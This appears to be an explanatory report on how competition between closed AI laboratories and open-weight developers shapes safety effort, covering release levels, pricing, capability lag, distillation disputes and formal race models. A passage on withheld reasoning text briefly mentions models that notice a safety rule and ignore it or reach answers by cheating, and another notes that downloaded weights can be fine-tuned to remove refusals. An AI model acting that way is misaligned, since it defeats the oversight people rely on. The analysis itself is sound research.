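# How competition between closed AI laboratories and open platforms affects safety practice

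## Closed laboratories, open-weight developers and hosting platforms

Companies that build large AI models distribute them in two main ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their strongest models, which they keep on their own computers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, all Chinese, publish models as files that anyone can download, mostly through the website Hugging Face. The two groups compete for many of the same customers, which affects how much work developers put into safety, what they tell outsiders about the dangers they find, and who is held responsible for harm.

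The files contain a trained model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A language model is in effect a very large formula for predicting the next piece of a text, and training adjusts its weights, often hundreds of billions of them, until the predictions are good. Training is expensive, but the finished weights can be copied for almost nothing. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware indefinitely and change its behaviour by training it a little further, which is called fine-tuning.

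A developer that doesn't want to release a model's weights can offer an API instead, an interface through which customers send text to a model on the provider's computers and receive its answers. The provider can filter requests, limit their number, keep logs and close accounts. These measures, together with training that makes the model refuse some requests, are its safeguards. A downloaded model retains this training, but whoever holds it can run it without the filters and try to train the refusals away.

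Closed laboratories and open-weight developers both publish model cards, which describe how they made a model, what it is for, where it fails and how they tested it. Nobody enforces a standard for model cards, so each developer decides what to include.

### Degrees of release

There is a good deal of room between a private model and a public one. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access. (Hugging Face employed Solaiman and funded the paper, though the scheme itself doesn't favour either end.)

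| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected outputs | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Smaller or restricted versions first, more later | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A chat window or web page | Midjourney |
| API | Queries from the customer's own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
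| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

Further down the table, outsiders can audit and study more, and the developer has less control. The staged level only partly fits this order because it is a release schedule that can end at any level of access; GPT-2 ended as a free download. A developer can also restrict any level short of fully open to people it has approved. This works fairly well with an API, because the provider can revoke access, but less well with files, because one recipient can share them with everyone else. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the first stage.

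The last two rows correspond to two terms that people often confuse. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. An open-source model also comes with enough code and information about its data for others to study and rebuild it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who builds such models, put the main releases of Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in the open-weight group. The open-source group was smaller and less commercial, and consisted of the research collective EleutherAI, the institute Ai2 and a few others. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the two because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the account of training data required by the standard definition, which the Open Source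 Initiative maintains. The press uses the terms more loosely. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that Meta was "open sourcing" the weights of a small model called Muse Glimmer, which makes it open-weight under the stricter definition.

Downloadable weights also come with conditions, set out in a licence. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and Alibaba's Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, both of which allow nearly any use, including resale. Other developers write their own terms, with acceptable-use rules or a separate contract for large businesses. Lambert points out that courts have done little to test these licences.

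### Available and accessible

Two years after the gradient, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond Release* that it left out access, meaning whether a given person can use a model once it is available. They divide access into resourcing (hardware and running costs), technical usability (whether there is an interface that a non-programmer can handle) and utility (whether the model does what the person needs, for instance in their own language).

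Their figures from early 2025 illustrate the difference between availability and accessibility. The weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were available to anybody, but running even a compressed version locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors. At about $25,000 each, these cost some $200,000 before servers and electricity. DeepSeek's V3 needed about $256,000 worth of processors. OpenAI had not released GPT-4's weights, but anyone with a payment card could use the model for $30 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). At that price $200,000 buys more than six billion tokens, so the closed model was more accessible to most people.

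Other companies narrow this gap by running open-weight models on their own machines and selling access, so many users of an open model reach it through an API rather than downloading the weights. For these users, the safeguards are whatever the hosting company has added.

How easily people can access and use a model affects both its harms and its benefits. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) gave the example of the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel on 1 January 2025. He had worked on the plan with ChatGPT, a closed system with an extremely easy interface. The hardware needed to run a very large open-weight model is too expensive for many researchers, and also for many people with bad intentions. But this protection depends on hardware prices and has been weakening. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most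 Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters (weights), twice as many as the big Llama model, running on two Apple desktop computers.

### What Hugging Face does

Hugging Face runs the Hub, a storage and distribution service for models and datasets. Its *Hub documentation* lists over 3 million models and 1 million datasets. Each has its own repository, a folder that keeps a history of every change, with the model card displayed alongside the files. Anyone can open an account and upload. The company scans uploads for malware, lets organisations restrict who sees their repositories, hosts demonstrations, and forwards queries to firms that run models for a fee.

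The Hugging Face Hub mainly distributes models made by others. Hugging Face trains some models of its own, the SmolLM series, and publishes them with their data and code, but this is a small part of its work. It therefore does not compete with the closed laboratories in the way that DeepSeek or Moonshot does. When a business switches from OpenAI's models to Moonshot's Kimi, OpenAI loses revenue. The business may have downloaded Kimi from the Hub, but the competitor is still Moonshot, which decided how to train the model, which tests to run and whether to publish it. OpenAI and Google also use the Hub to distribute their own open-weight models.

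Hugging Face has a stake in open release, because its platform grows when developers publish weights. The company argues in its documentation that no single company will "solve AI" alone. Its ownership may also change, as Nvidia has agreed to buy it. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, calls Nvidia the largest contributor of open models to the Hub. The sale was still pending on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

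### How the split arose

Until 2019, developers mostly published their language models. In February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. It released the model in four sizes over nine months, while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms. This is the turning point in Solaiman's timelines. Restricted release became more common afterwards, and by 2022 language models under six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. Solaiman allows that this could be because stronger models need more care or because large companies are the ones able to build strong models and keep them private, but the timelines aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

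OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API in 2020. With GPT-4, in March 2023, it also stopped describing how it had built the model. The technical report omitted the model's size, hardware, training method and dataset, citing both the competitive landscape and safety. Since both were reasons to withhold the same details, outsiders couldn't tell how much each had influenced the decision.

Meta, by contrast, released model weights. In February 2023 it gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks copies were circulating freely. In July it made Llama 2 available for general download under a licence that permitted most commercial use, and in 2024 it released Llama 3 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The best-known open-weight models in 2023 and 2024 were American.

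In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced models of this type a few months earlier but said little about how it trained them. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, along with a paper on the method. It also released smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The smallest could run on a personal computer. Within months, other Chinese developers also released open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5. OpenAI published open weights again in August 2025, with gpt-oss.

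### Who is open and who is closed at the end of 2026

Anthropic is the clearest example of a closed laboratory because it offers its Claude models only as a service. OpenAI and Google are also closed laboratories because they keep their main GPT and Gemini models private, but both publish less capable models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The strongest open-weight developers are still Chinese, chiefly Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

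Meta has switched between open and closed releases. After Llama it built a new model family, Muse, which it at first kept closed. It published the weights of the small Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and of the much larger Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, took the October release as a change of direction, but the change was partial at most, because a few days earlier Meta had unveiled a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the published model is most likely a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, released when Meta already had version 1.3 in service. The licence requires products to display the words "Built with Muse", imposes an acceptable-use policy and requires large companies to negotiate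 separately. At the end of 2026, Meta therefore keeps its best model closed and offers an older one with open weights. OpenAI and Google do roughly the same, but Meta's open model is much larger than theirs.

Model rankings reflect the same division. According to Mozilla's reading of a widely used index, the four highest-scoring models on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that by early December the best open-weight model trailed by about three months.

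### Secrecy about weights, methods and safety findings

People usually call an AI company open or closed based on whether it releases its models' weights. A developer can also share or withhold its methods (the code, data and training procedure that would let a rival build something similar) and its safety findings (what its own tests and experience have shown about how the model can do harm). Solaiman similarly distinguishes between access to the model, the parts needed to replicate it and the parts needed to analyse its risks.

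A developer can share much of one of these and little of another. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's weights and disclosed almost nothing about its methods, yet it published a long document on the dangers its testers had found, including ones it had tried to fix. Google wrote a model card for PaLM, an earlier language model, but kept the weights. In October 2026, Meta let anyone download Muse Spark Open, but the announcement offered no training data. The model card contained detailed safety results, though Meta had not yet published the full evaluation report. Outsiders could start testing the model that day, but they could not learn from the weights what Meta had tried before release or what had gone wrong.

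Developers also have different motives for withholding each kind of material. According to Solaiman, they withhold the means of replication to protect their competitive position and intellectual property and to prevent misuse. For the material that supports risk analysis, the paper lists intellectual property, consent and privacy, but not competition. In practice the two kinds of material overlap, most of all in the training data. A rival could use this data to copy the model, and an auditor needs it to trace the sources of the model's biases, so a company that withholds the data to keep it from rivals also keeps it from auditors.

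## How open-weight models compete with closed ones

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough hardware can sell the same model. A firm that downloads and hosts DeepSeek's or Moonshot's weights hasn't paid for the research or the training, so it can profit at any price above what it spends on processors, electricity and staff. When several firms host an identical model, customers have little reason to pay one much more than another, and the price moves towards the cost of computing. A closed laboratory has similar computing costs, but its revenue must also pay for developing its models.

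Customers can often switch models with little work. Many services accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so a programmer can switch by replacing a web address, an access key and a model name. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) describes trying Moonshot's newest model this way on the day it went on sale.

A closed laboratory can charge at most the open model's price plus what its model's extra ability is worth to the customer. Suppose a host charges $2 to process an insurance claim with an open model, and the closed model makes fewer mistakes, which saves the insurer $3 per claim. The insurer will pay up to $5 for the closed model. If the next open release makes almost as few mistakes and the saving shrinks to 50 cents, the most the insurer will pay falls to $2.50, even though the closed model has not changed. The laboratory can cut its price or release a better model, perhaps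 with less time for safety testing.

Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes the result as perpetual catch-up. Once a permissively licensed model can do a task, that task becomes much cheaper, and the best closed models are used for more valuable ones. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in the newsletter, predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automation. It also suggests that closed laboratories could build a lead by training directly on user feedback, which developers can't collect from downloaded copies of their models.

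Three things weaken this competitive pressure. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so only firms with a lot of hardware can host it. Moonshot also sold the model through its own API for twelve days before releasing the weights, so no other host could undercut it during that time. Finally, switching models is harder for customers who depend on the surrounding software that stores a model's memory and connects it to email, files and other tools. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), chief technology officer of Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, argues that closed laboratories are making this software hard to leave. Krikorian advises developers to keep an open model ready even if they mostly rely on a closed one.

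### Prices

Open models are usually cheaper than closed ones, but the difference varies widely. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 that put open models' prices 70 to 90% below those of equally capable closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares costs for two pairs of models, each with one open and one closed, on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These figures use each developer's advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less.

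The price gap is narrower for the strongest open model. Willison lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol was already on sale when Moonshot set Kimi's price, and no other host had the weights yet, so Moonshot may have charged as much as customers would pay. The match with Sol is therefore consistent with open models forcing closed prices down, but doesn't show that they are.

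Prices per token can also be misleading, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2.11 per task and Opus 5.5 costs 2.8 times as much. That is a bigger difference than the token prices suggest, though Kimi is slower and gives longer answers.

### How far open models lag

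How much a closed laboratory can charge depends on how far its models are ahead of open-weight ones. The usual measure is lag, the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. To calculate it, Raschka takes an open model's score on the day its weights become public, finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high, and counts the days between.

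Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index Raschka used, which combines many tests and keeps a common scale over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag grows each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days, which Raschka reports as three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days at launch and DeepSeek-R1 by 130.

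These numbers depend on choices such as which dates and tests to use. Counting to the day Moonshot opened its API, rather than the day it published the weights, would make Kimi's lag at launch 52 days. The choice of tests can make a much bigger difference. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four benchmarks and judged that Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to close the gap with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then more than a year old.

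The trend is also hard to project. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin used a plot of such lags to predict that an open model would reach the frontier on that date, but on that day Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When they instead required the open model's main score to be strictly higher, the average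 lag in the same data was six months.

Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on tests their developers can't see in advance, plausibly because those developers tune more aggressively to public tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, also reports that open models lag by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

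The lag in cybersecurity is longer than Raschka's general figure. Barry estimated it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), using a version of Epoch's index built from security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind the estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had by then reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

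AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by more on a long task than on short ones. It tested models on 70 short security problems and on simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on the short problems. On the long attack it matched only a model almost seven months older, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the gap has since broadly held. Kimi matched a closed model from June 2026 on three new simulations, about five months after that model came out.

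All of these estimates compare released models, but closed laboratories also hold stronger ones that they have not released. This makes little difference to prices, since customers can't buy an unreleased model. It matters more for judging how long society has between the development of a dangerous ability and its appearance in a free download. The estimates count only from the closed model's release, and the ability may exist inside a laboratory for months before then.

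### A third of the work for four percent of the money

Krikorian states that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about four percent of the money, and credits both numbers to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*. That is a smaller share of the money than one might expect if open models are cheaper and only a few months behind closed ones.

The four percent matches a result in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that lets customers use many companies' models from a single account. MIT Sloan reports that closed models earned nearly 96% of the revenue that passed through the site from May to September 2025. But closed models also processed close to 80% of the tokens, so open models processed about a fifth, not a third.

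The one-third figure matches a different analysis of OpenRouter's traffic, by OpenRouter itself and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to PaperAgent's summary, *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, that analysis found that open models account for roughly one-third of use. If Mozilla's numbers come from these two studies, the claim combines a usage share from one with a revenue share from the other.

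If open models process 20% of the tokens and earn 4% of the revenue, a closed token costs six times as much as an open one on average. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, which Nagle wrote for the Linux Foundation about the same research, gives this ratio. If open models processed a third of the tokens and earned 4% of the revenue, a closed token would have to cost twelve times as much, which is double the ratio in the report.

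Describing this as "the world's AI work" is harder to justify. OpenRouter handles about 1% of global spending on running AI models, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that its customers are more willing than most to use open ones. Open models therefore probably have a smaller share of the whole paid market. However, OpenRouter's data excludes models that companies run on their own machines. Tokens are also a poor measure of work, because a model that gives longer answers uses more of them for the same task.

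The shares also change quickly. In June 2026 the investor Tunguz found that open-weight models produced 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that came from models identifiable as open or closed. If closed tokens still cost six times as much, open models would account for about 27% of spending on those tokens. This is a rough guess because prices have changed, and Tunguz notes that use jumps after each launch as developers try the new model. Still, the four percent figure looks out of date even for OpenRouter.

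The 2025 data support the narrower claim that open models on OpenRouter had a much smaller share of revenue than of use, partly because they were cheap. It is harder to explain why so many customers kept paying six times as much for closed models. PaperAgent's summary describes demand as surprisingly insensitive to price, while a study that Björkegren cites found that open models' share of one marketplace changed with their relative price and ability. So price pressure exists, but customers don't automatically choose the cheaper model. When they do choose an open model, the revenue may go to the company hosting it instead of the one that paid to train it.

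### How bond markets react to releases

Björkegren looked for signs in bond yields that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. He used yields on long-term American government bonds, which are the annual return a buyer gets at the current price. In theory, these yields should rise, after inflation, if people come to expect AI to bring either enormous wealth or human extinction, because both make saving less worthwhile. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found in 2025 that yields instead fell around the release of major models, nearly all of them closed.

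Björkegren added open-weight releases, bringing the total to 23 open and 24 closed between late 2022 and 2025, and tracked bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Björkegren adjusted for the general trend and for overlap between these periods. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. When Björkegren pooled the two groups, the effect was close to zero.

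The difference of 27 to 30 basis points between the groups would be unlikely to arise by chance (p below 0.01). The rise around open releases is less certain on its own, with p-values from 0.04 to 0.08. In several checks, Björkegren could not clearly distinguish it from ordinary movements. Open models tend to be weaker than closed ones, and many are Chinese, but neither test scores nor country of origin consistently explained the pattern.

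Open models might push bond yields up by leading many ordinary firms to borrow money to build their own systems, or by leading investors to expect more growth or more danger. The bond data can't separate these explanations. The method also assumes that the timing of releases is unrelated to other economic news. With 47 releases in under three years, a few coincidences could affect the results.

Share prices would show more directly whether open models threaten closed laboratories' profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in this period. In 2023 and 2024, the shares of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and other large technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Many of these differences were not statistically significant, and for Google and Amazon the difference reversed when Björkegren included 2025. The study is decent evidence that bond markets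 moved differently around the two kinds of release, but it provides little evidence about who will lose money.

### Distillation and secrecy

Distillation lets a developer narrow a competitor's lead by using the competitor's own model. The developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. This can be much cheaper than paying experts to write good answers or discovering a training method by trial and error. The weaker model doesn't acquire the stronger one's weights, and it learns mainly what the questions cover. Developers routinely distil their own models, as DeepSeek did with R1, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed, and closed laboratories' terms of service generally forbid it.

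In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that in the autumn three American security agencies took action against distillation, Anthropic complained again, and OpenAI published its first report on its countermeasures. Chinese developers released few notable models for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences, which some observers took as a sign that the developers had depended on distillation.

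Moonshot denies this, and a company representative attributed the jump in performance of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to original changes in the model's architecture. 佘 adds that Moonshot produced K3.1 Pro despite the new defences, and argues that distillation can help a developer catch up but not take the lead.

Neither side's argument settles the matter. A better architecture helps a model learn efficiently from any text, so Moonshot could have improved the architecture and also trained on Claude's answers. It could have collected those answers before Anthropic tightened its defences. Two months without a release also prove little, since developers release models at irregular intervals. Outsiders can't tell how much of the catching up is due to distillation, because they can't examine the best evidence, which would be Anthropic's account logs and Moonshot's training data. Even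 if distillation can only help followers, a closed laboratory still has reason to worry, because its prices depend on how closely they trail.

Closed laboratories have responded by showing customers less of their models' reasoning. This text is particularly useful for distillation because it shows each step as well as the result. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it gave users a summary of the reasoning and withheld the full text. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and keeping the option of monitoring the model's reasoning.

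The same text can help researchers find out whether a model noticed a safety rule and ignored it, or reached a correct answer by cheating. If a laboratory hides the text from everyone to keep it from rivals, outside researchers have to rely on the summary or the laboratory's own checks.

Laboratories also restrict who may use their models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, citing distillation among its concerns. Request limits and bans on suspicious accounts make large-scale copying harder, but they can also obstruct independent testing, because a researcher who sends thousands of systematic questions may look like someone collecting training data. By contrast, anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1 on their own hardware can query it as often as they like and read all its reasoning.

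## How competition affects safety effort

Safety work takes time and staff that a developer could otherwise use to make its model stronger or sell it sooner. A closed laboratory with a long lead can accept some delay. If a downloadable model is only slightly worse than its own, the laboratory may lose customers or its lead through the same delay. Researchers have modeled this trade-off mathematically, and a well-known model from 2013 gives a simple rule for how much safety a developer can maintain with a given lead.

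### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is how good it is at building AI, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that picked 0.8 has a one in five chance of disaster.

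Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity can reflect lost profits as well as hatred.

How careful the winner is depends on what the teams know. Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and write Δ for the gap between the leader and the second team. If the leader picks safety level s, the second team can overtake only by accepting a level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. If the second team stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. Overtaking pays when

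s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety level as far as Δ/e before the second team has a reason to cut corners and overtake. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader picks Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader picks a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a level just under 0.2, and it would prefer that small chance of success to losing, which gives it nothing. When the leader stays at 0.3, the second team can catch up only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain and leave it nothing to gain from winning.

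If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%, even though the leader is as capable as before. If enmity were 0.5, the same two leads would allow safety levels of 0.6 and 0.2.

Open weights can shrink a lead in this way, because a follower can download a strong model, study it and train it further instead of starting from nothing. In a later paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that openness about code and science could make the competition so close that no team could win while using a safety method that slowed it down. He expected openness about safety methods to help.

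The numbers in these examples aren't forecasts, and a lead of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any number of months. Among other simplifications, the model assumes one race with one winner. Real laboratories sell a series of AI models, and a careless developer in fifth place can still do harm. The model also treats every precaution as a handicap, though customers will pay for some kinds of safety.

### What rivals know about each other

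Armstrong and colleagues also modelled teams that know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race and cutting corners on safety gains little, but a team can win by taking risks if μ is small.

Teams may know nobody's capability, not even their own, because a laboratory may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the remaining problems are. In that case, if one of n teams lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But lowering safety also adds a risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), again with a maximum of 1.

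The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for three sets of numbers:

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, two teams with no information about capabilities both take full precautions, because cutting corners isn't worth it against an average rival. Letting them see each other's capabilities only adds risk in this case. Some pairs will discover that they are nearly level, and the leader will then have to cut its precautions to stay in front. Pairs that discover they are far apart will be no safer, since they would have taken full precautions anyway.

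Teams that know only their own capability fall in between. Only a weak team cuts corners on safety, and it wins only if its rivals are weak too. When every team's capability is public, two strong teams may also cut corners because they are closely matched.

Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception, shown in the last row. With lower enmity and a smaller μ, public information can be safer than private information. A leader that sees a gap of 0.5 or more takes full precautions, while a team that knows only its own capability always skips some in case a rival is close. Adding teams usually raises the risk, as the second row shows, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot.

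Open release changes both how many teams compete and what they know about each other's models. Anyone can test published weights, so a laboratory can measure quite precisely how strong an open-weight rival's latest model is. It can also test other closed laboratories' models through their APIs, but not the ones they have not released.

A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), gives a reason for laboratories not to hide their abilities. In it, two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. They race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, probably because each firm will hold back only while it can see the other doing so. This problem doesn't arise in Armstrong's model, where teams choose only once.

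Which model of competition fits better depends on whether laboratories think one breakthrough will settle the contest. If they do, learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to hurry. If they expect to compete for years, knowing how close their rivals are lets them respond to each other's restraint. Long-term competition seems to fit better, since laboratories release several AI models a year and watch one another closely, though their leaders sometimes talk as if one breakthrough will settle it.

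Experimental evidence is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links risky choices to a player's position in the race, the opponent's behaviour and what happened in the first round. These findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered. In the game, a risky choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt other people. Every version of the game included a rival, so the experiment can't show how much safer the players would have been without one. Still, the findings are a reason to watch developers who are behind. Armstrong's model leaves out the danger these developers might pose, because in that model only the winner can cause a disaster.

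### Free models and the size of the prize

The opposing argument is that open models should make the race less intense. A laboratory that builds a model first earns less from it if anyone can soon download one nearly as good, so it has less reason to hurry. Similarly, in the economics of patent races, on which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* builds, firms compete harder when the prize for coming first is larger.

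The argument fits into Armstrong's formula. A laboratory or country that loses the race does better if it can still use a free model, so the value of losing, 1 − e, rises and enmity, e, falls. The leader's safety level is Δ/e, so open release can lower it by shrinking the lead, Δ, and raise it by reducing enmity. If the lead fell from 0.3 to 0.1, as in the earlier example, enmity would have to fall from 1 to one third to keep the safety level at 0.3. If enmity fell to 0.2, the safety level would rise to 0.5.

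The formula doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on how much free models reduce the reward for being first compared with the reward for being second. The market evidence favors the pessimists. Many customers still pay extra for closed models, so a laboratory that keeps releasing better ones can keep charging more. This gives it a reason to release the next model sooner, which economists call escaping competition.

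Lower profits from being first may also leave less money for safety researchers. Laboratories and governments also race for reasons other than sales. A free model that is months behind does little for a government that wants a military advantage or a laboratory that wants AI to speed up its own research. The argument that open models discourage racing would be much stronger if they matched closed ones within days, because then nobody could profit from being first. At a lag of months, they probably shorten the time a laboratory has to earn back its costs without removing the motive to race. This is a judgement about incentives, and nobody has measured the effect on safety spending.

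*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more developers moves resources towards speed, which seems to make things worse for safety. Open weights make entry easier, so this result counts against the argument that they calm competition, except where the new entrants only host or adapt models that others have trained.

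### When customers pay for safety

Competition can increase spending on safety that customers notice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. For example, travel agencies might use the model as a chatbot, and an agency suffers if the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for more safety training.

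An agency's cost per sale is a + b/N^β. Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive the remaining errors are, N is the effective amount of safety data, and β sets how quickly more data helps. If β is one half, an agency needs four times as much data to halve the cost of errors. The agency's own data helps more than the supplier's because it is closer to the agency's work.

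In this model, competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others, so part of its gain is its rivals' loss. The supplier may spend too little, because its safety work benefits all the agencies but it recovers only part of that benefit when it bargains over fees.

This result is relevant to open weights, although Tsoy's main model has a single supplier and no competition between open and closed ones. In Tsoy's model, the supplier earns money from safety only through access fees. An open-weight developer collects no fee when a business downloads its model, so it lacks this motive to make the model safe for those users. It may still care about its reputation and about customers of its own API. The business that downloads the weights has a strong incentive to add its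 own safety training if it is the one that pays for accidents.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which limits how widely the favorable findings apply. A travel agency loses customers when its chatbot is rude or wrong, but not when the same model helps a stranger attack a power company. Competition can therefore give developers a reason to fix errors that annoy paying customers while they neglect dangers that fall mainly on other people. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety raises investment in this market, but a very strict one may delay adoption or drive the supplier out.

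### Competitor clauses

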